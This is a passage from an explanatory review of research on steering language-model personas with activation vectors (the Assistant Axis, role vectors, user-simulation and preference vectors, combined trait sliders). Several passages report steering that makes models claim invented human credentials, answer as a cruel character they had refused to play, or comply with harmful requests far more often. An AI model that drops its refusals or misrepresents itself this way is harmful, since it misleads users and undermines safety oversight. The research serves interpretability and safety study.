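When steered, Qwen invented detailed biographies for its characters, though the prompts described only how the person works. It answered the nutritionist prompt as Dr. Elara Quinn, who had more than a decade of experience and three professional credentials, whereas the unsteered model answered as "your AI Nutritionist" and pointed out that it wasn't licensed. Its mentor character came from a small town in Alabama, went to college in New Mexico, and later lived in Chicago, New York and Berlin.

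These details may not vary much. In the published examples, Qwen's debugger is Alex Carter and its secretary is Evelyn Carter, while Gemma's psychologist is Dr. Evelyn Veritas. A few selected answers don't show how often names repeat, but the models seem to fill in a missing identity with whatever details are most readily available.

The secretary's answer also shows a limit of the test. She gives her name, a sentence about managing correspondence, and "How may I assist you this day?" She still sounds much like an assistant, but her answer is a success because the judge's instructions counted any answer giving a human name as a human role. All five questions ask about identity, so they test whether a model will claim to be someone else, but reveal very little about whether its economist reasons like an economist or would still claim to come from São Paulo ten messages later.

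### The mystical register

At high steering strengths, the models shift from invented professionals to a theatrical voice. Told to be a judge and asked who it was, Gemma answered without steering as "Judge LawBot", an AI. With steering, it replied, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". In the role of a debugger, Qwen changed from Alex Carter to C-17, a character who prays to a god of the code. Even when asked directly whether it was a large language model, Qwen answered as an accountant who embodies the calculator and the spreadsheet.

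In Llama, steering could replace a human character that suited the prompt with one that suited it less. When told to be a planner and asked its name, the unsteered model introduced itself as Ethan Thompson, a strategic planner who helps organisations use their resources well. After steering, it paused "to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos" and gave its name as Ka'zion.

The mystical speakers also resemble one another. Lu and colleagues' appendix includes five steered answers from Llama, for a researcher, a planner, a moderator, an engineer and an economist. The word "tapestry" appears in four of them, and in three of Gemma's five. Strong steering seems to replace one default voice with another, so it removes the assistant without adding much to the range of characters the model can play.

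Anthropic, which summarised the research for a general audience, notes that this style appears regardless of the prompt, and suggests that it may be what "average role-playing" looks like at its extreme. The algebra makes that plausible. Steering away from the assistant with strength α gives

h′ = h − αv = h + α(r̄ − d)

where r̄ is the average of the role vectors. Every prompt receives the same push, from the assistant towards the average of all the roles. That average includes ghosts, bards, pirates and prophets. What they have in common, compared with an assistant, may well be a fondness for dramatic language.

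### A push without a destination

The four invented roles show why the axis can't determine which character replaces the assistant. If the default assistant is at (8, −6) and the average role is at (0, 0), the axis is also (8, −6), and steering away with a strength of 1 subtracts it. This moves the tutor from (1, −7) to (−7, −1), where the bard is, and the reviewer from (11, −2) to (3, 4), where there is no role. Both scores on the second component stay the same. The starting point comes from the prompt, and the vector contains no information about whether the tutor should become a bard, a pirate or a human tutor.

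In the experiment, a system prompt always supplied a role. Steering made the models more likely to adopt that role fully, and the models then invented whatever details the prompt left out. Steering can therefore help a writer whose economist character keeps saying that Alibaba made it, but it doesn't control the character's age, temper or opinions.

Small changes in the steering direction can also change which character the model produces. Lu and colleagues repeated the test using the first principal component in place of the axis. The overall effects were similar, but Qwen's output included invented human experiences more often and was mystical less often. A writer who wants plausible human characters from Qwen may therefore do better with the first component.

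A character's distance from the assistant is a weak indicator of its morals. Harmful answers become more common far from the assistant, but in Qwen the angel and demon characters lie at a similar distance from it, and the demon is much more willing to help with harmful requests.

### What the axis does in base models

The base version of Gemma 2 27B has a similar axis, which suggests that assistant training didn't create it. Lu and colleagues gave the base model the role-played answers that the instruct version had written, then repeated the PCA on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the instruct model's corresponding components. In both models, the default assistant's answers fell at one end of the first component.

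The vectors for individual roles matched even more closely, at above 0.99, but that number is probably less informative. Jorgensen and colleagues found that activations share a large common offset, which alone could make two average vectors look alike. PCA removes the average first, so its figures are better evidence. They show that the base model distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it reads them, but not that it would write them.

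In a second test, the researchers steered the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis taken from their instruct versions. They gave each model the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted these by occupation or trait.

Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals. Speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose became much rarer in both models. Friendly, kind and helpful speakers became more common. Other trait changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

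These were human speakers, so the axis in base models seems to separate helpful professionals from other kinds of people. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant character comes mainly from these professionals and that post-training later adds the association with being an AI. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* similarly finds that trait directions form early in pre-training. If steering toward one end of the axis suppresses spiritual speakers before any assistant training, steering the other way might well bring them out, which may help explain the mystical register.

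The evidence for the origin of the axis comes from only two base models and a few sentence openings. Still, the PCA and steering results support the same conclusion using quite different measurements.

### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues extracted their axis from English answers, so it could partly reflect how English speakers write. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) re-extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions. Even with this smaller set, their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

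The axes for other languages differed much more. Their similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, with Spanish the closest at 0.911 and Swahili the furthest at 0.378. Noise explains some of the gap but not most of it, because two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the less its axis resembled the English one. Chinese was an exception, with plenty of web text but a similarity of only 0.621. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may have an extra component related to following rules.

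Qwen also played roles less fully in languages with less web text. The judge counted 82% of its answers as full role-play in the languages with the most web text and 38% in those with the least.

In practice the choice of axis mattered less than these angles suggest. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages on prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The difference was consistent but small, so most of the steering effect seems to come from the part of the axis that languages share.

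Each axis also makes the model more inclined to produce certain words. In 26 of the 31 languages, the closest match for the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". Chinese literary terms dominated the other end, which supports the idea that this end is closer to a literary manner than to any particular character.

### Features of the assistant, the role-player and the story

A difference of means combines everything that separates two groups into one direction. If role-played characters are less helpful and more poetic than the assistant, steering along the Assistant Axis will change both traits at once. *Many Are My Names*, published in August 2026, used sparse autoencoders to look at these kinds of differences separately.

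A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is how much of that direction the activation contains. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions, so nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any one token. A feature is a direction together with its amount. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by checking when a feature is active and what happens when they steer with it.

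The study used Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model than those Lu and colleagues mapped, and a dictionary of about 65,000 features at each of three layers. It compared three settings. In the first, the model answered as the assistant. In the second, it played one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories about other characters. The prompts were highly emotional, which was meant to make the speakers easier to tell apart. The model produced 42,500 short outputs in total.

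The researchers kept features that were active often, differed between settings, and still appeared after they reworded the prompt. They then strengthened and weakened each feature on 12 test prompts, and a judge model described the effect. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the early, middle and late layers. Some made the text more literary, and others changed its tone or introduced a concept such as teaching or machinery. Only 15 brought out the assistant, either directly or by giving another speaker its habits or AI identity.

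Several of these assistant features stayed active during role-play. One, which makes the model validate and comfort the user, was active in at least 99.5% of outputs from the assistant and from each of the four characters, including the robot and the dog. A feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of outputs, depending on the character. In stories, nearly all the features for the assistant's habits and identity were inactive.

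The study also found features that distinguish a speaker immersed in a part, which it calls Immersive Simulation Mode, from one describing it from the outside. Strengthening these features gave characters more depth, mannerisms and poetic language. Weakening them made the model describe, as an assistant, how it would play the part. The table shows how often two kinds of feature were active in each setting.

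| Setting | Features for the assistant's habits | One immersion feature |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 82% on average | 4% |
| Role-play | 57% on average | 45% to 100%, depending on the character |
| Story | At most 2% | 100% |

Jane had the lowest role-play immersion figure, at 45%, and was the character closest to the assistant in tone and subject matter. But the features that bring out the assistant activated most strongly in the robot.

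Some of this evidence favours a single axis, because several separate features move activations along roughly the same line. The researchers computed their own difference of means between the assistant and the four characters, then measured how steering with individual features moved activations along it. They focused on 11 literary features that brought out the assistant when weakened. Strengthening these features moved activations towards the characters, and weakening them moved activations towards the assistant. In most later layers, these shifts were larger than those from randomly chosen features.

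One number can't describe all three settings. Role-played characters and story characters are both immersed, but they differ in how much of the assistant remains. At least two things can vary, and the Assistant Axis probably mixes them, so it seems best to treat it as a useful summary of several differences that usually occur together.

This might explain Evelyn Carter. If steering away from the assistant mostly adds immersion, a secretary could gain a name and a literary style but still offer help as the assistant does. *Many Are My Names* didn't test this, because it didn't break Lu and colleagues' axis down into features.

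The immersion features sometimes became active in the assistant setting too. Gemma's was active in 23% of replies to users expressing stress and 16% of replies to angry users, and some replies with the feature active included stage directions or theatrical language. Similarly, Lu and colleagues had found that, without any steering, conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the nature of AI moved all three of their models away from the assistant end of the axis. In simulated emotional conversations, Gemma's immersion feature was strongly active from the first reply, while a similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B began at zero and reached the level seen in role-play by the fourth turn.

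The main pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B with independently trained autoencoders. At the three layers examined, the assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the role-played characters, and 0, 2 and 4 with the story characters. Finding the pattern in two models makes it more credible, but both models are small, and the study used only four characters and outputs of about 50 tokens. If the pattern holds more widely, a character that a chat model describes in a story may be further from the assistant than the same character played in conversation.

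## Role vectors: steering toward a particular character

Steering away from the assistant leaves open who replaces it. A role vector is a direction for one particular role, such as lawyer or chatbot user, so it gives the push a destination. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means:

v = r − d

The role vector is r − d, where r is the average activation when the model plays the role and d is the average when it answers as itself. The Assistant Axis is d minus an average over hundreds of roles, so it can't isolate any one role.

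### Twenty-nine roles and a multiple-choice exam

*Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) was an early attempt at role vectors, using 29 roles, most of them occupations such as chemist, dentist and lawyer. The aim was to find out whether steering could make a model better at a subject, not whether it could make the model speak as someone else.

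For each role, a language model wrote 128 short requests that a person in that role might make. The researchers averaged the activations on these requests and subtracted the average for 128 general requests. The chemist vector therefore contrasts a chemist's requests with general ones, and the model never plays a chemist. A vector built this way could easily represent the topic of chemistry more than the character of a chemist.

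They tested seven small open models on 2,457 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine from 62% to about 65%, and the mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to 30%. The gain in mathematics is hard to interpret, because guessing among four options gives 25% and the electronics technician vector helped just as much. The researchers also picked each vector's layer and token position by its score on these same questions, which tends to inflate the gains.

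To test whether a vector represented its role, Potertì and colleagues steered the model while asking it what a diamond symbol stood for. With the chemist vector, Llama 3.1 8B answered that the symbol represents a chemical structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged whether each answer related to the intended role. Only 16% of the directions that had improved exam scores produced a role-related answer. They never scored whether steered models expressed a role in ordinary writing, so their results provide little evidence about character.

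### Testing whether a vector belongs to its role

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, measured role expression directly, using vectors they built for six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The occupations included a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor and a cashier. The lawyer and the law professor have similar knowledge but approach it differently, so a vector that captured only legal knowledge would not distinguish them.

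Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other five. For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation of the default model answering that question. They then averaged the two groups with equal weight:

v = ½ v_own + ½ v_other

Without this weighting, the 75 outside questions would dominate. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for role expression. Answers that scored below 2 didn't count, and a 3 counted more than a 2.

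Before steering with the vectors, the researchers checked them in three ways:

- They repeated the extraction 30 times. With ordinary random sampling, vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.9.
- They measured the angle between roles. The lawyer and the law professor were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, and every repeated vector was closest to its own role's average.
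- They compared vectors built from a role's own field with vectors built from the other questions. In Qwen, the similarity averaged 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles.

The third check is the most informative for character work. If the lawyer direction still appears in answers about athletics, it probably captures some of a lawyer's manner as well as legal subject matter.

Steering then worked well in Qwen, raising the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. An answer counted as a success if it received the top score for role expression and at least 75 for coherence. A judge choosing among all six roles identified the right one for 37% of steered answers and 17% of unsteered answers, the rate expected from guessing. The success rates look low partly because most questions lay outside the role's field, where even a real lawyer might give an unremarkable answer. Still, an ordinary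 role prompt did at least as well overall.

Llama's vectors passed nearly all the same checks but barely steered it, so a stable, distinct vector for a role doesn't guarantee that the model will play it. The gain was 7.0 points when the model always chose its most probable next token, and indistinguishable from zero with random sampling. The problem wasn't specific to roles, since the researchers' vector for answering in French produced coherent French in 77% of Qwen's answers and none of Llama's. Runjin Chen and colleagues had steered the same Llama model with trait vectors from opposed prompts, which suggests that the method may be at fault.

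### What the roles have in common

Any two role vectors share whatever changes when a model stops answering as itself. Suppose the lawyer vector is (4, 3) and the cashier vector is (4, −3). Their average, (4, 0), is the shared part. Subtracting it leaves a role-specific part of (0, 3) for the lawyer and (0, −3) for the cashier.

The lawyer vector has a squared length of 4² + 3² = 25, of which the shared part contributes 16, or 64%. If the model's activation is (1, 1), adding the shared part moves it to (5, 1) for both roles, so the larger part of the vector does nothing to distinguish them. Adding the specific part moves the activation to (1, 4) for the lawyer and (1, −2) for the cashier.

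Sampedro Mazon and colleagues split each of their six vectors the same way, using the average of the six. The shared part accounted for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen, and 65% to 84% in Llama. They then steered Qwen with each part separately.

| Direction added | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whole role vector | 22.8 |
| Role-specific part | 16.9 |
| Shared part | 4.4 |
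| Random direction | 2.4 |

The shared part did little better than a random direction, even though the researchers added it at a slightly greater length than the specific part. Most of the effect came from what distinguished one occupation from another. The specific part's gain varied widely around its average, from 3.3 points for one role to 50.0 for another. The test covered only one model at one sampling temperature.

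The shared part is closely related to the Assistant Axis. Averaging r − d over all the roles gives r̄ − d, which is the formula for the axis with its sign reversed. That would explain why the shared part moves a model out of its default character without making it a lawyer. But the two averages cover very different sets of roles, and the researchers didn't compare the directions. The shared part may also partly reflect a missing sentence, since the role prompts replaced the line in Qwen's default prompt that states the model's identity.

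### The chatbot user as a role

Lawyers and professors are fairly close to the assistant, since their work also involves answering questions. Chatbot users are on the other side of the conversation. They ask for help, leave out details, get confused and sometimes give up.

Developers want models that can play this role because they test AI agents on simulated users, which are much cheaper than real ones. The simulated users tend to be polite, thorough and persistent, so an agent can appear to succeed in conversations that a real person would have abandoned.

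In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would correct this. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 categories, such as programming and fiction. Their main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, read each conversation and wrote a paragraph reflecting on it from the user's perspective, then another from the assistant's. It did this with three wordings of the instruction, and a judge discarded reflections that didn't represent the assigned role.

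The vector is the average difference between the paired reflections:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Here D is the set of conversations, and each h is the activation at the first token of a reflection. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its topic should largely cancel out. To steer, the researchers scaled the vector to the length of the activation at each token, so the strengths below are fractions of that length.

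The reflections don't read much like user messages. In one published example, about a message congratulating a graduate, the user's reflection is as polished as the assistant's and discusses the importance of recognising hard work. If steering with this vector produces short, casual messages, it can't simply be reproducing the style of the text the vector came from.

Steering did have that effect. The researchers gave the model 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and asked it to write a request to an assistant for each one. The prompt didn't tell it to sound like a human user. A judge scored each request from 1 to 5 on three features of user style. The table gives the results for layer 11 at a strength of 0.3.

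| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Holding back detail | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the user | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Toward the assistant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Human ratings followed the same trend. Thirty people rated a sample of requests, and their average rating rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at a strength of 0.3.

The requests were short partly because the model copied the goal's wording. At a steering strength of 0.1, about 30% of a request's words matched the goal's wording in order, and at 0.3 about 63% did. The furniture request began "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", which is nearly the goal with a greeting added.

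### Giving up, and being a confused student

In a more demanding test, Jeong and colleagues had the model predict, after each assistant reply, whether the user would continue or stop. They used 735 real conversations, each of which ended after eight exchanges.

| Steering strength | Conversations in which the model predicted leaving | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 5.4% |
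| 0.2 | 55.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 66.8% | 4.4% |

Steering made the model predict more often that the user would leave, but hardly improved its predictions of when. With steering at 0.3, it predicted that users would leave after the first reply in about 15% of conversations. The simulated user became more impatient in general, not better at recognising frustration. Predicted departures rose from 52% to 69% in conversations that ended because the assistant had failed in some way, and from 27% to 56% in those where the user had got what they wanted.

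The user vector seems to oppose the assistant character. The researchers extracted directions for 20 traits associated with assistants and compared each with the user vector. Most had negative cosine similarities, with accommodating, rational and cooperative among the most negative. A few, including patient and deferential, had slightly positive ones. The similarities were modest, so the user role is more than the reverse of these assistant traits.

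In the fullest test, a tutoring simulation, the model played a student struggling with mathematics in a conversation of up to 15 student turns. A judge compared each simulated conversation with one involving a real student and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. Steering at 0.3 raised the overall score from 2.61 to 2.73. The writing style score rose from 2.10 to 2.33, while the interaction score, which covers behavior such as how the student asks for help and handles errors, stayed at 3.13.

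The gain of 0.12 is well above the variation between repeated judgements, and steering Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. But the improvement is small, and Qwen reached 3.50 without steering when the prompt described the real student and specified message length.

Several things changed even though the interaction score was flat. The researchers also used a model to label what share of students' messages showed particular behaviours.

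| Behaviour | Real students | Unsteered | Steered at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering made the simulated student misunderstand things about as often as a real student, which it almost never did without steering. But the steered student also made far too many mistakes and expressed too much doubt, and it still asked twice as many questions as real students did. More steering can't fix this, because a single vector changes all of these behaviours together and each needs a different correction.

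Strong steering also made the students less individual. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, steering at 0.3 lowered overall similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. When it described how the student interacts, similarity rose slightly at 0.1, from 3.19 to 3.24, then fell to 2.97 at 0.3. A judge also ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly they showed the features in the description. The most strongly steered version came last in about 39% of comparisons, against 25% expected by chance.

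This makes sense because the researchers built the vector by averaging over hundreds of users, so it pushes a terse student and a chatty one in the same direction. Jeong and colleagues suggest looking for narrower directions, one for each kind of user behaviour.

The vector may be more useful for monitoring. In unsteered tutoring conversations, projection onto the vector correlated with similarity to real students (0.43, or 0.31 after accounting for message length). In a separate set of long simulated conversations, the projection fell as the conversations went on. A developer could use that drop as a warning that a simulated user is slipping back into the assistant's habits, although the correlation is too weak for judging a single conversation.

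### Preferences that carry over between characters

Role vectors concern what makes characters different. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether characters with very different tastes still use some of the same internal mechanisms to make choices.

They offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it completed. From these choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then fit a linear regression that predicts a task's utility from the model's activation at the end of the task description, and used the regression weights as a preference vector. All the data came from the default assistant.

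Next they prompted the model to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so he tended slightly to prefer what the assistant avoids. The vector's predictions for Kross had a weak positive correlation (0.24) with his actual utilities. If the vector only recorded the assistant's tastes, that correlation should have been slightly negative too. Vectors fitted to the other characters also carried over better than the similarity of the characters' tastes would suggest, for every pair tested.

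The steering results were much stronger. The researchers added the vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. Averaged over the six characters, the chance of choosing a given task was about 5% when they steered against it and about 95% when they steered towards it. They could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This counts against the idea that the vector simply makes the model follow its character prompt more closely, since that would push Kross towards harm.

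On open-ended questions, the effect of steering depended on the character. With the Kross prompt, a small amount of steering raised a judge's evilness score from 3.1 to 4.9, while the default assistant stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The unsteered model refused to play Kross when asked what makes a meaningful life, but the steered model answered as Kross and praised "a perfectly timed misfortune".

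Plausibly, the characters partly share a way of representing an option as good, and the character determines which options are represented that way. Steering along this direction would then roughly amount to pushing the model further toward what its current character favours. This might strengthen a character when the model keeps slipping back into the assistant, without requiring a vector for that character. However, the method would be imprecise. At a strength of 0.05, it also raised the default assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

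The sharing is only partial. When Gilg and colleagues fitted a vector to one non-assistant character and applied it to another, its predictions correlated more with the first character's utilities (0.67 on average) than with the second's (0.43). They also found no clear sign that vectors fitted to different characters lean towards a common set of preferences. That is awkward for the view that one underlying agent plays every character, since the vectors might then be expected to reflect that agent's preferences. Removing the assistant's preference vector from Gemma's activations changed only 1% to 2% of its choices, so the vector is evidently not needed for most of them.

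The steering result may not hold in larger models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a preference vector predicted the assistant's choices even more accurately than in Gemma, but steering with it shifted those choices by about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. That pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned this Qwen model to be a sadist, after which the assistant's preference vector predicted almost nothing about the sadist's choices, and vice versa. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant's vector did carry over to eleven fine-tuned characters. The two fine-tuning tests used different models, characters and training data, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuned character tends to develop its own preference mechanisms.

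## Building a character from several directions

Extracting a separate role vector for every character soon becomes laborious. It would be easier to extract a few trait vectors once and mix them, so that a chemist could be nervous and inventive in one scene and calm and inventive in the next. The recipe would be a weighted sum,

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where each v is a trait vector and each α is its steering strength.

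### What the sum assumes

The recipe assumes that the vectors' effects add up, that steering one trait mostly leaves the others alone, and that doubling a vector's strength roughly doubles its effect. The last assumption holds only within limits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a power-seeking vector peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and then declined. In the other direction, it levelled off near −0.6.

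Interference is easiest to see when two directions overlap. Suppose the warmth vector is (1, 0) and the sycophancy vector is (0.8, 0.6). Both have a length of 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. A writer wants a therapist who is warm but not sycophantic, so they add one unit of warmth and subtract one of sycophancy:

(1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6)

The activation has moved by 0.2 along the warmth direction instead of 1, and by 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.2 along the sycophancy direction instead of −1. Each push has cancelled four-fifths of the other. If the writer wanted both traits, the sum would be (1.8, 0.6), which moves the activation by 1.8 along each direction and risks oversteering.

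In theory, other strengths solve the therapist's problem. Strengths of 5 for warmth and −5 for sycophancy give a push of (1, −3), which moves 1 along warmth and −1 along sycophancy. But this push is five times as long as the original one, and long pushes tend to make the text incoherent.

Ogasawara and colleagues ran into this conflict with real vectors for the same two traits. Their unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering against sycophancy lowered it to 46.0 but also lowered warmth to 26.5, and adding the warmth vector as well raised warmth only to 30.0. They then measured how much of each vector each activation contained and set those amounts to target values. This raised warmth to 43.0 without making the model any more sycophantic than simply adding the vectors did. The therapist is still much colder than the unsteered model, and Ogasawara and colleagues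 suspect that the two traits are partly inseparable.

### The case for addition

*PERSONA* (February 2026) provides the best evidence that adding vectors can work. It extracts ten Big Five vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including opposites such as outgoing and solitary or nervous and calm. It steers at the 20th layer and measures the results with a personality questionnaire rewritten as everyday scenarios.

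Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. The researchers then held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and raised the compassionate one from −1 to 2. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion stayed within about a point of its starting value.

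They then checked whether side effects add up too. The nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601, so making the model nervous also makes it somewhat careless. The table gives trait scores out of 100, with each vector at strength 1.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
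| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

With both vectors applied, the model became almost as inventive and almost as nervous as it did with the corresponding vector alone. The side effects were even closer to the sum of the separate effects. The vectors increased carelessness by 0.7 and 7.7 points separately and by 8.4 points together.

Addition works about as cleanly here as it could, but inventive and nervous are a favourable pair because their vectors hardly overlap. Other pairs in the set overlap a great deal, such as calm and dependable, with a similarity of 0.751, and calm and careless, with −0.714. A calm but careless character would be a harder test because the two vectors would work against each other, as in the therapist example.

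Trait scores seem less proportional to vector strength on the 100-point scale than on the questionnaire, where most rose in nearly straight lines. The first unit of strength added 81 points for the careless vector and the second added only 12, while the nervous vector added 33 and then 51. The score for the self-interested vector reached only 20.8 at a strength of 2. A writer therefore can't assume that equal strengths produce equal amounts of each trait.

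### A new mixture for every reply

A character's mood changes during a conversation, so PERSONA also includes a method for changing the mixture. Before each reply, the model reads the character's description and the latest message, then predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each Big Five dimension. The method ignores coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. For the others, the sign selects the vector (outgoing or solitary, for example) and the size sets its strength. The method then steers that reply only with the sum of the selected vectors.

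In one example, the character is Marcus Johnson, who runs a food truck. Someone invites him to join a local association while his queue is growing and tomorrow's food isn't ready. The unsteered model thanks them and calmly explains that it needs to manage its time. The steered model begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you", then complains about the generator and the health inspector.

The researchers tested this on 800 turns of conversation in six models. A judge preferred the steered replies overall in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. The steered replies won only 48% to 61% of comparisons on the depth and relevance of the information. Precise coefficients seem to matter, because rounding them to −1, 0 or 1 reduced the overall win rate in Qwen2.5-7B from 83.4% to 75.2%.

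The baseline was the model's direct reply, which had no separate step for working out how Marcus would feel. That step might have improved the replies even if the model had received the conclusions as text instead of vectors. The win rates are therefore good evidence that the whole procedure helps, but weaker evidence that the vectors themselves do.

### Sliders that allow for one another

A user who wants to set several traits by hand needs each control to keep working when the others change. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that separately trained vectors don't do this well. The researchers steer each trait at its own layer, so once the first vector has changed the activations, later layers receive activations unlike any their own vectors were trained on.

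They solve this by training the vectors in order. The first comes from a classifier that separates text high in one trait from text low in it. To train the second, they collect activations from both the unsteered model and the model steered with the first vector at random strengths. The third classifier's training data includes the effects of both earlier vectors, and so on. Each later classifier has to find a direction that still separates its two groups when the earlier vectors are in use.

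In the therapist example, suppose warmth is the first slider. Random pushes along (1, 0) make the first number nearly useless for recognising sycophancy, so the second classifier relies on the second number and learns a direction close to (0, 1). Moving the sycophancy slider then no longer changes warmth, but the new direction omits whatever sycophancy shared with warmth. Adding one unit of warmth and subtracting one unit of the new sycophancy direction gives (1, −1), which still moves 0.2 towards sycophancy along the original vector.

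Hoppe and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to test a character high in extraversion and neuroticism and low in agreeableness. The table shows trait scores from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, and a large rise usually means the text has become less fluent.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
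| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in order | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in order moved every trait much further and damaged the text less. The separately trained vectors may have been a weak comparison, though, because they were classifier weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found can steer worse than a difference of means. The table also covers only one profile, and the test asked for self-descriptions of under 15 words, which are weak evidence of how the character would hold up in a long conversation. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active.

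*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tested a simpler approach, forcing all the vectors to be perpendicular. It used Big Five vectors, among which extraversion and openness had a similarity of 0.682. The side effects shrank, but steering became much weaker. The overlap between two traits seems to contain part of what makes each vector effective.

### When sums fall apart

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tested addition on a wider set of targets: 36 writing preferences, including sarcasm, rhyme, emojis and the style of a children's book. Its researchers first tuned each vector's layer and strength separately, with a minimum average coherence of 75. They then combined pairs in four ways:

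- **Orthogonalised:** remove the part of the second vector that lies along the first, using v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁)v̂₁, where v̂₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1. Then add the two.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at full strength at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
- **Unit length:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength.

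The table shows how many points of trait expression a pair of vectors lost on average, compared with using each one alone, and how coherent the text was. The unit-length results are for layer 20.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: loss | Coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
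| Unit length | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Some of this loss comes from the averaging itself. An average of two vectors contains only half of each, so both traits should weaken even if the vectors don't interfere. Placing the vectors at different layers keeps both at full strength, but it made the text incoherent in both models. This is a little surprising, since *SYNC* describes earlier work in which spreading vectors across layers worked better than merging them at one layer.

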